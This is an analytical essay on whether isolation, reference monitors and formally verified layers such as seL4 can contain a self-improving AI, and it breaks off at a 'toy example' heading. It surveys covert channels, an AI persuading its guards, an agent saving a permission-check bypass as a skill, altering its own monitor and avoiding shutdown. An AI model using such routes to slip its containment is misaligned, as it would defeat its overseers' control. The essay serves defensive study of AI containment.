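# Can External Cyber Defence Contain a Self-Improving AI?

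## What external security is and what it would have to hold against

External security is the set of measures that people place around an AI system to limit what it can do: isolation from other computers, limits on access, monitoring, and a means of shutting it down. These measures don't depend on the system's goals, unlike alignment, which is the work of making the system itself act as its developers intend. External security aims at containment, which means keeping the system's effects on the world within a permitted set. Any effect outside that set is an escape, so a program that deletes files on the wrong server has escaped even if it never copied itself anywhere. The system's environment is everything it could change, including its host machine, networks, other organisations' systems, and people. A barrier is any single technical, physical or procedural measure that blocks or limits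 what the system can do.

A self-improving system is the hard case because its own work makes it more capable, so a barrier that held last month now has to hold against a more capable system.

### Why anyone would want a defence that survives failed alignment

An AI that shared human values and accepted correction would need no container. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) grant this in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, but add that ordinary experience with software suggests developers are very unlikely to get such a system right on the first try. Developers also have to run a system to find out whether it is safe, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) observe in *The AGI Containment Problem* that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe may not be safe themselves. This is already a practical problem. OpenAI's October 2026 post, *Securing our frontier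 model training environment*, explains that models in development may not yet have finished their safety and alignment training. Until they have, developers need a way to contain them that doesn't depend on the models behaving well.

Security fixes are also held to a higher standard of proof than trained refusals. Alderson, a developer who blogged about the containment failures of 2026, writes that trained refusals stop bad requests most of the time, but a security flaw counts as fixed only if the fix works every time.

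*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents the case for two defences as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In this tree, catastrophe occurs only if containment fails and the system's goals are unsafe. The paper assigns no probabilities, but if each defence failed one time in ten, to use an invented figure, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail one time in a hundred. However, a system clever enough to defeat its barriers may also be clever enough to hide bad goals from its testers. The two failures would then tend to occur together, and the second defence would add much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

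Babcock and his co-authors describe containment as a tool for developing and testing AI systems until better safety properties exist, not as a replacement for alignment. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (November 2026), Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, asks for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it and stays effective as agents grow more capable.

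### Three grades of self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists uses of "self-improvement" that range from a chatbot revising its own answer to systems that carry out AI research on their own. Three levels are enough here. A system may learn within a task by trying something, reading the error message and trying again, but keep nothing once the run ends. It may improve from one version to the next through saved notes, reusable tools or further training. Or it may build its own successor.

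*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between local improvement, persistent adaptation and what it calls recursive development, where the system changes the procedure that generates and selects later changes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction. None of these processes requires a lone program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that capable machines could help design more capable ones. It stresses that the improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

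A defender needs to know different things for each grade of self-improvement. If the system learns only within a task, the barriers have to hold for one run, and wiping the machine afterwards restores the starting state. If gains carry over between versions, wiping the machine is no longer enough. Gong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. Later work then starts with that shortcut available, so a test of the barriers against the old version gives little evidence of how they will hold against the new one.

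An AI that builds its successor may be working on the training code, the safety tests and perhaps the barriers themselves, so the defender must also ask who checks that work. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* (November 2026) reports that nobody has built an AI that does this fully autonomously, although the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The article also reports a concern that if successors arrive faster, researchers will have less time to evaluate each one and set up safeguards. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues judged that "light" containment, which takes a developer about as much effort as adopting a software library, would probably not suffice for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves.

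### The confinement problem

The core technical problem is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, such as a tax calculator that needs to see a firm's accounts. Access controls can stop the program from touching other files, but the customer also needs to be sure that it does not pass the accounts to the program's owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a wrong tax calculation leaves the customer with the wrong answer as evidence.

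Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program can use storage, by leaving data in a file that someone else reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, because the owner must receive a bill for the service and the amounts on the bill can encode a message. Or it can use a covert channel, a path that was not meant to carry information. In Lampson's example, the program varies its load on the machine, which changes the computer's speed, and another program observes the changes.

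Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information, so they would have to be barred too. The workable version lets the program call others if each is either confined as well or trusted not to leak. The operating system has to be trusted, and it must control what the program feeds into each remaining channel, for instance by slowing the program down so that its effect on system load conveys no information. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson also allowed a less demanding option, which is to accept some leakage and cap its rate. Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on Lampson's note, as lecture slides from Purdue University summarise it, found that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that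 closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

Two of Lampson's remarks apply to AI. He wrote that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program, which is the idea behind external security. He also wrote that the defender has to list every channel and block each one, though he doubted that any rigorous way exists to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His problem was narrower than containing an AI. He worried about information getting out, whereas the people containing an AI worry about any unauthorised change, including changes to the records they use to judge it.

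### How barriers fail, and what they rest on

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. It is like a defect in a model of door lock that lets people jiggle it open and that the maker doesn't know about. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, also covers flaws in hardware and firmware. A misconfiguration is a well-designed barrier set up wrongly, like a good lock on a door left on the latch. Finding a zero-day takes skill, but finding a misconfiguration may take no more than trying the handle. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by a manager at a security firm, says that the AI incidents of 2026 included both, and that instructions to a model cannot make up for weak infrastructure around it.

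Every barrier depends on a trusted base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the barrier to hold. A hotel-room safe protects a passport only if its keypad and the hotel's override code both work as they should. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines this base as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a computer's security policy. The word "trusted" misleads people. TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* explains that it means security depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust.

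An air gap removes the connection altogether. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an arrangement in which two systems have no physical link and data crosses only by hand, such as when a person carries a disk across a room. But Babcock et al. (2016) warned that developers may create connections to get around a technical problem, and that an air gap does not protect the test records or test hardware inside it.

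Defence in depth means arranging several barriers so that one failure does not cause an escape. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched public databases of known flaws and found a critical flaw from the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at. They therefore proposed combining different kinds of barrier, because an attack that defeats one barrier would also defeat an identical one.

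### One agent on one machine

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code runner or a browser. Suppose a company gives an agent a bug to fix and lets it run code on a single machine, where it may read and change only the files in one folder. The agent could get beyond those limits in four ways.

| Route | What the agent could change | Barrier on the route |
|---|---|---|
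| Host | Other programs, files and settings on the same machine | A sandbox or virtual machine, which walls off part of the computer for the agent's code |
| Network | Other computers, in the building or on the internet | A firewall that refuses every outgoing connection the company has not approved, or an air gap |
| Shared services | Code libraries, databases and logs that other machines also use | Narrow access rights, and a separate copy of the service for each run |
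| People | Whatever staff run, approve or plug in after reading the agent's output | Rules on who may talk to the agent, and a second person's approval before anyone acts on its output |

Shared services are an easy route to overlook because the company opened it on purpose, to give the agent the code libraries it needs for its job. The barrier on the human route is a procedure rather than a machine. It can be as strict as anyone likes, but stricter limits make the agent less useful. An agent that may only answer multiple-choice questions has little room to persuade anyone, but it also can't fix many bugs.

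Barriers serve only one of the defender's three tasks, prevention. The defender must also detect attempts and breaches, and respond by stopping the system, cutting its connections and restoring what it changed. The time between an intrusion and its discovery is called the dwell time, and the intruder can act undisturbed until it ends. A tripwire links detection to response by shutting the system down automatically when a monitor detects a problem. Without such a link, detection may not stop anything. Alderson gives the example of an alert at OpenAI in June 2026, when the responders correctly worked out what was happening but the run continued.

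### An intruder that starts inside

An ordinary hacker has to break in from outside, using equipment the defender has never seen. The agent starts inside, with tools the defender gave it. Shirey's glossary would class it as an insider, an entity with authorised access that uses it in ways nobody approved. This puts the defender at a disadvantage, but the agent also runs on hardware the defender owns, so the defender can pause it, wipe it, run it again on the same inputs and study what it did. The 2017 guidelines add that researchers control everything a contained system learns from, so hiding the details of its container is more feasible than keeping secrets about a product in public use. The defender can also switch the agent off, but the 2016 paper cautions against relying on this too heavily, because a system that understands its situation may find ways to avoid or get around being switched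 off.

The best-known handicap in security is that a defender must close every way through, because an attacker needs only one. If a system has $n$ possible ways out and each is open, independently, with probability $p$, then the chance that at least one is open is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a hundred ways out and a one per cent chance for each, that chance is about 63 per cent, so the system is more likely open than shut even though each way out is very likely closed.

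A less discussed counterpart is that an intruder must avoid every detector, and one slip can be enough to give it away. If an escape takes ten steps and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the intruder completes all ten unnoticed about 11 per cent of the time. Lampson made this point in 1973, remarking that a misbehaving program may be trapped by its own attempt to escape. Defence in depth helps on both counts because it forces the intruder through several barriers in a row and gives the detectors more steps to watch. But both calculations assume independence, and a capable adversary will look for one flaw that opens several barriers or one action that blinds several detectors. The second calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the alarm.

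### Four views and four questions

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. There are four views in this debate. The first is that no barrier holds against a much more capable system. The second is that a proven barrier holds however capable the system is. Its supporters rely on the reference monitor, a component that checks every action, cannot be bypassed or altered and is small enough to verify. They also rely on formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. The third is that defenders will stay ahead by using AI themselves. This depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The fourth is that security buys time and cannot be the whole defence.

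They disagree on four questions. The first is whether defenders can fix flaws faster than an AI can find them. The second is whether detection and response can keep pace with a system that keeps improving. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that so far detection has not. The third is whether a system can be isolated and still be useful. A barrier with no openings may be the easiest to prove sound, but it also blocks all useful work. The fourth is whether counter-measures can still work if a system does get out.

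## The view that no barrier holds against a much more capable system

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge defended this view as early as 1993. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Vinge was replying to Eric Drexler, who expected superhuman machines soon but thought that rules or physical barriers would let people examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given a few years, he wrote, such a prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set the prisoner free.

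At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thought take about five minutes of the masters' time. If a guard checks once a day, the prisoner experiences about 2,700 years between checks. Vinge considered this the mild case, because the prisoner has an ordinary mind that merely runs fast. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach a human insight, and he suspected a similar gap between people and what he called a strongly superhuman mind.

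In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses confinement, which he calls boxing. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his idea of boxing as physical or informational containment that limits a machine's sensors and its means of acting. Complete isolation, for instance inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, could mean giving up the benefits of having the machine. But according to the paper, Bostrom holds that safety cannot be fully guaranteed if the machine has even a minimal communication channel.

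The philosopher David Chalmers described the same dilemma in terms of leaks. Ideally, an AI would act freely inside a simulated world from which no information could get out. But people learn nothing from a simulation they don't observe, and observing it lets information out. An AI that knows it has observers may persuade them to release it. Even without direct contact, it could learn enough about people from human texts to behave in ways that lead them to release it. A strict design would therefore also have to stop information about people from getting in. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave such a world almost certainly would, though he thought the method was more promising for early systems.

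In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Yampolskiy took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a stricter confinement protocol, which he said "might delay" the harm. He went further in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing from evidence in several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI and noting that nobody had formally established that they can.

People who work on containers are hardly more hopeful. Babcock and colleagues cite Vinge alongside Ray Kurzweil, who called intelligence "inherently impossible to control", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose AI-box experiment suggested that the human guard was a weak spot. Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably eliminate every flaw that a person could find. But they saw no reason to think that any existing sandbox could withstand a smarter-than-human system, or that any future one would.

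### The argument from unknown routes

Most of these positions rest on the same argument. Designers block the escape routes they can think of. As a system becomes more capable, it can think of more routes, so it is more likely to find one that nobody blocked.

A little notation makes it easier to see what the argument needs. Let $R$ be all the routes by which a system could cause an effect outside its permitted set, $B$ the routes that the designers have blocked, and $S$ the routes that the system is able to find and use. The system can escape if

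$$S \cap (R \setminus B) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if at least one route it can use is one that nobody blocked. Self-improvement enlarges $S$. The designers can enlarge $B$ by blocking more routes, but first they have to know that those routes exist, or find a barrier that covers them anyway.

There is decent evidence that designers don't know all of $R$, and Lampson's doubt that anyone could list every channel supports this. Babcock and colleagues mentioned exotic possibilities futurists have raised, such as hardware that acts as a radio without being built as one. They were more worried about flaws in ordinary sandboxes, because people kept finding new flaws at a rate that suggested many more remained.

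Defenders can estimate how many flaws of some kinds they have missed. Suppose two teams search independently, each finds 20 flaws, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. But this method works only for the kinds of flaws that people find. The argument is about flaws that neither team could have imagined, and the overlap between the lists gives no indication of how many of those exist.

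### A larger search needs something to find

None of this shows that an open route exists. In chess, a king and a bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, because no arrangement of those three pieces is a checkmate. Even a computer that searches a billion moves a second cannot win from that position. In the notation above, if $R \setminus B$ is empty, the size of $S$ makes no difference.

Vinge's thought experiment also depends on an open route. His prisoner gets out because the house has a data link and the masters act on what they receive through it. If they never acted on the prisoner's advice, even a million years of thinking about what to tell them would not help him escape. The example is good evidence that a slow guard should not take advice from a fast prisoner, but weaker evidence that the barriers themselves would fail.

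However, a computer in a building, unlike chess, has no complete set of rules. A player who cannot win on the board might still tamper with the clock or bribe the arbiter, and no analysis of chess positions would reveal this. Similarly, an engineer can show that a barrier has no gaps under some description of the machine, but that description may be incomplete. For example, Lampson's program signals by varying the load on the machine, an effect not included in a list of file permissions.

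So the argument from unknown routes amounts to the claim that nobody has a complete description of a real machine and its surroundings. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than "no barrier holds", because an effect missing from the description may be of no use to a system trying to get out. The defender will have trouble telling whether it is. A barrier that has withstood a weak system for a year may have no usable gap, or it may have one that a successor with a larger $S$ will find on its first day.

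### From the halting problem to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to replace this kind of plausible reasoning with a proof that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can compute. A peer-reviewed version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. The steps below follow the 2016 text.

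The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take another program's text and use the procedure to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. It would then loop forever if the prediction was that the program halts, and stop if the prediction was that it loops. When given its own text, the contrary program would therefore do the opposite of whatever the procedure predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

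Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm as follows.

1. Assume that a function Harm exists. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running that program on that input will harm people. A guard could then allow a program to run only when the answer is "no".
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs $T$ on $I$ and, if $T$ finishes, carries out some explicit operation that harms people.
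3. Running $T$ harms nobody, because $T$ is an abstract computation cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if $T$ halts on $I$, and does none if $T$ runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer "yes" means that $T$ halts, and "no" means that it doesn't:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every $T$ and $I$. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

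To apply this to containment, the authors assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that the state of the world can supply it with any input, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any behaviour that some programs show and others don't. On their reading, no general test could tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

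They illustrate the practical difficulty with the busy beaver, a tiny program that writes as many marks as possible before it stops. The record holder with five working states writes 4,098 marks and takes 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, nobody had managed to prove that about 40 other machines of that size never stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. This history shows that even very small programs can be hard to analyse, but also that people can answer particular cases of a question that no general method can solve.

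### What the theorem leaves open

Much depends on the definition of "containable", which requires a control strategy to stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and to allow it to act otherwise. The second requirement is very demanding. A guard who refuses every program never lets a harmful one through, and a guard who refuses every program he can't analyse is just as safe and still gets some use out of the rest. Neither meets the definition, because both turn away harmless programs. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect sorter of programs, which a defender who can accept some wrongful refusals doesn't need.

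Step 3 is odder, because the proof that containment is impossible assumes that a machine isolated from the world can't hurt anyone. It also requires the function Harm to do its checking in isolation. Someone who believes that no barrier holds shouldn't accept these assumptions about a real computer. The mathematics is still valid, because an abstract machine has no surroundings to affect. But the proof shows that predicting what a program will do is impossible, and it takes isolation for granted.

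Real computers also have finite memory, while Turing's abstract machine has an endless tape. A closed computer with $n$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^n$ different states. If it is still running after $2^n$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So there is a general method for deciding whether such a computer will halt. The method is useless in practice, since 300 bits allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a closed computer, but a defender who hopes to predict one exhaustively is hardly better off.

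The paper notes that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any proof of safety, and trust them in practice. It expresses doubt that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence but, despite its categorical title, acknowledges that computability theory can't settle whether it would.

### Stopping a step without predicting it

Sixteen years before that paper, Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out what a security mechanism can do without predicting a program's behaviour. His *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program as it runs and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class. By definition, such a monitor has information only about the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, not about later steps or what the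 program would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules stating that some specified bad thing never happens. The rule has to meet three conditions. First, someone must be able to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs. Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "run $\sigma$ obeys the rule". Then no continuation may repair a violation, so for any finite run $\tau$ and any continuation $\sigma$,

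$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma).$$

And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, where $\sigma[..i]$ stands for the first $i$ steps of the run:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]).$$

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "nothing read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, where any attempt to send a message ends the run.

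Now give the monitor a program that does the following:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. If $T$ finishes, read the firm's accounts.
3. Send the accounts to an outside address.

This program breaks the rule if and only if $T$ halts on $I$, so no general method can determine, for every $T$ and $I$, whether the rule will be broken. $T$ might be a search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, which mathematicians have sought for centuries without finding one. But the monitor can enforce the rule without predicting whether the search will succeed. While $T$ runs, there is nothing to stop. If $T$ finishes, whether after a second or a thousand years, the monitor uses one bit of memory to record the read at line 2 and ends the run at line 3.

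The same method works for HaltHarm, provided that the harmful operation has to pass through the monitor as a recognisable request. The monitor stops every run that is about to break the rule and leaves all other runs alone. It takes only a few lines of code, even though no program can perfectly sort all programs into those that will break the rule and those that won't.

This is a considerable advantage with a self-improving system. The rule applies to the steps a program takes, so it stays the same when the program rewrites itself, whereas a forecast about the old version would have to be redone. Schneider also showed that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules at once, which gives defence in depth a formal basis. A rule stricter than necessary also works, but it stops some harmless runs.

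### Harm that looks like a permitted step

The reply to Schneider is that a monitor can rarely recognise a harmful step by its name. It can in HaltHarm, which contains an operation whose only purpose is to hurt people. At a real interface, the steps have names like "write file" and "return answer". Suppose an agent checks dosage tables for a hospital and returns one with a wrong figure. The monitor allows this because returning tables is the agent's job. The harm occurs weeks later, when a nurse relies on the figure. To prevent it at the interface, the monitor would have to predict what the figure will lead people to do, which is the forecasting problem again.

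Containment, as defined earlier, is about effects on the world, while a monitor's rules apply to the steps a program takes. Enforcing those rules can therefore contain the program only if every unwanted effect requires some step that the monitor can recognise as forbidden when the program attempts it.

Some rules are beyond a monitor even without people in the picture. The table gives examples based on Schneider's analysis.

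| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens a file without permission | Yes | The forbidden attempt is itself a step |
| Secret data has no influence on what outsiders observe | Not exactly | The answer depends on how other runs would have looked |
| Everyone who asks for a resource gets it eventually | No | However long the wait so far, it could still end |
| Nobody waits more than 1,000 program steps | Yes | The monitor can stop the program before it takes the last step |
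| Nobody waits more than ten seconds | No | The monitor can stop a program but not the clock |

The rule about secret data matters most for containment because it applies to covert channels. For example, a program could leak a secret bit by replying after one second if the bit is 0 and after two seconds if it is 1. The leak is visible only when the two runs are compared. A defender can close this channel by holding every reply until the two-second mark, which is a stricter rule than necessary. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks generally work this way. The fix slows some replies, and it helps only if the defender thought of timing.

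The rule about ten seconds fails for a different reason. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's setting by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. For a physical machine, the second group may be large. A monitor on the network connection can block a message, but it cannot control the heat that the processor gives off.

Schneider's guarantee also holds only if every action goes through the monitor and the program cannot alter the monitor. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, attributes the same requirements to James Anderson's 1972 account of the reference monitor. The rule against sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way of sending, so the designers have to find them all, and Schneider warned that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The argument from unknown routes therefore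 applies even to the best reply to the impossibility proof. An AI that helps to write its own infrastructure could also alter the monitor in the ordinary course of its work, if the code it maintains includes the monitor's.

### What survives of the impossibility claim

If an AI can build successors without restriction, each successor is a new program, and the theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly sort all of them into harmless and harmful before they run. Using a more capable AI as the inspector doesn't help, because the limit applies to every computer. Developers who plan to let an AI design its own replacement and then check it for safety must either restrict what the AI may build or accept that the check will reject some harmless designs, miss some harmful ones, or sometimes give no answer.

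The theorem does not imply that nobody can contain a superintelligence. A monitor can enforce a rule about a program's individual steps, however capable the program is, as long as the program cannot bypass the monitor or tamper with it. Whether a real monitor meets those conditions depends on its engineering, not on the halting problem.

The remaining argument, from unknown routes, is much stronger in some settings than in others. If a machine's only intended connection to the world is one wire that carries a yes or a no, its designers may still have missed other routes, such as its power supply or the people who maintain it, but they could plausibly go through the possibilities one by one. An agent with a browser, a code library server and a dozen colleagues has far more ways to affect the world, and its designers would be unwise to claim that they know them all.

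Harm through permitted outputs is harder to deal with because it requires no flaw in the barrier. Even the machine with one wire could give a wrong "yes" to somebody who acts on it. A stronger barrier would not help, so the defender would have to limit what people do with the answer.

The more careful proponents of this view do not go as far as saying that no barrier holds. Yampolskiy denies that people can *fully* control advanced AI, and according to Alfonseca and colleagues, Bostrom denies that a channel can be *fully* safe. Both claims are about certainty, so someone could accept them and still think a good barrier is worth building. Vinge goes further and calls confinement "intrinsically impractical", but his argument assumes that the people confining the AI take its advice.

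## The view that a proven barrier holds however capable the system is

Schneider's theorem shows that a monitor can enforce a rule about a program's steps without understanding the program. Some researchers go further and conclude that a correctly proven barrier would hold against any system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even, so no amount of computing power will find an exception. A proof that a barrier has no open route would therefore answer the argument from unknown routes, at least for the routes the proof covers.

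A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. They therefore propose letting AI write software together with a proof that the software obeys a stated rule, known as proof-carrying code. Hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, as long as it had no influence over the checker. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics.

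The 2023 paper also calls this the only path to guaranteed control. It argues that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is true of properties that have no proof at all. But a system whose safety nobody has managed to prove may still be safe, because a proof may exist that is too long for anyone to write down. Failure to find a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but not evidence that the property can be violated.

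Tegmark and Omohundro propose eventually replacing powerful neural networks with ordinary, verified software that does the same job, which goes well beyond building a barrier. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) take a much more modest approach, leaving the AI as it is and proving something about the software through which it acts.

### The reference monitor

The reference monitor goes back to a 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force, which set three conditions for it. The monitor must check every action, so one that covers file access but not network messages fails. The agent must not be able to alter the monitor, so one that keeps its rules in a file the agent may edit also fails. The monitor must also be small, because nobody can reliably tell whether one with a million lines of code meets the other two conditions.

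Current designs still depend on these conditions. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require an agent to turn each intended action into logical constraints, which a solver compares with fixed safety rules. The core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average, and no attack succeeded in the scenarios they tested. But they assume that the agent cannot bypass the monitor or change its rules, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels (unintended leaks of information, for example through timing). Their results are therefore evidence that the check works when every action reaches it.

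### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof of this kind is about seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept this part as small as they could and moved jobs such as running devices into ordinary programs.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, the low-level language closest to the processor's own instructions. They proved functional correctness, which means that the C code always does what its specification says. To do this, they wrote three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a more detailed version that someone can run, and the C code itself. They then proved that each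 description refines the one above it. This means that whenever the lower description takes a step, the upper one allows a matching step, and the two end up in matching states again. If $M_A$, $M_E$ and $M_C$ are the abstract, executable and C versions, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "refines", then

$$M_C \sqsubseteq M_E \ \text{ and } \ M_E \sqsubseteq M_A \ \Rightarrow \ M_C \sqsubseteq M_A.$$

The proof allows for any behaviour by programs running on the kernel, including faulty or malicious behaviour, so it applies however capable a program is. Under the proof's assumptions, no request from a program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed argument. Later proofs established integrity and confidentiality, meaning that one program cannot change another's data or learn its secrets without permission.

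Klein and colleagues put the design and coding of the kernel at 2.2 person-years and the proof at about 20, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and most of the rest into reusable tools. The proof came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

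The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The project is reporting on its own work, but the comparison is still informative because the same developers wrote both kinds of code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the proof takes for granted. The main items matter for anyone who wants to put an AI on top of it.

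| Assumption | Consequence for a container |
|---|---|
| A few hundred lines of assembly code are correct | People have reviewed this code, but the proof doesn't cover it |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound state | A fault here could undermine the kernel before the proof begins to apply |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | A flaw in the chip can defeat correct software |
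| Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved | AI computers depend on graphics processors, which access memory this way, so the software that controls them needs a proof too |
| The hardware model includes every channel that could leak information (confidentiality proof only) | The project says outright that this is false, and its proof doesn't cover timing |

The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. The project has since removed this assumption for some processors by checking the machine code itself.

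### The HACMS trial

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested software of this kind in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter on which engineers used seL4 to keep the onboard programs apart. In 2016, Quanta Magazine reported on a trial held the previous summer, in which a red team hired to attack the system started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer. To take over the aircraft, the team had to get from there to the flight controls, and it failed to do so in six weeks. Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who started the programme, said the attackers could not break out or disrupt the helicopter's operation in any way.

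This is a good model for an AI agent, which also starts inside with access the defender gave it. The trial also tested things the proof leaves out, such as whether the engineers had set up the kernel correctly. But a failed attack by one team of people over six weeks is limited evidence about a system that could make many more attempts, or think of different ones. If seL4's assumptions hold, the proof rules out attacks on the kernel that the red team never tried. The trial gives some reason to believe those assumptions, but a more capable attacker might still find one that fails.

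### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney apply the same method to AI agents. An agent's model only produces text. A separate program, the agent framework, turns that text into actions such as opening a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney call this framework the containment layer and prove that it enforces a policy whatever text the model produces.

They begin with a typed action interface, which is a fixed list of the kinds of action the agent may request and the information each one takes. "Read a file" might take a file path, for example, and "call a tool" might take the tool's name. The agent can request any file or tool, but it can't add a new kind of action.

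The verifier treats the model as a procedure that may return any value the interface allows, in any order. Programmers call this "havoc". It assumes nothing about the model's goals or ability, so replacing the model with a more capable one leaves the proof unchanged. For each requested action $a_i$, the layer moves from state $s_i$ to state $s_{i+1}$ and produces an event $e_i$, which may be "nothing happens" if it rejects the request. If $\Pi$ is the policy and $A$ is the set of all possible actions, the layer has to satisfy

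$$\forall a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots \in A,\ \forall i:\quad \Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}).$$

In words, every event obeys the policy, whatever sequence of requests came before it. As with seL4, the proof first establishes this for a simple abstract model and then shows that the more detailed model of the layer refines the abstract one.

The result applies to the real world only if every effect the agent can have passes through the interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. The proof assumes this condition, which is the same as Anderson's first condition.

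### A toy example

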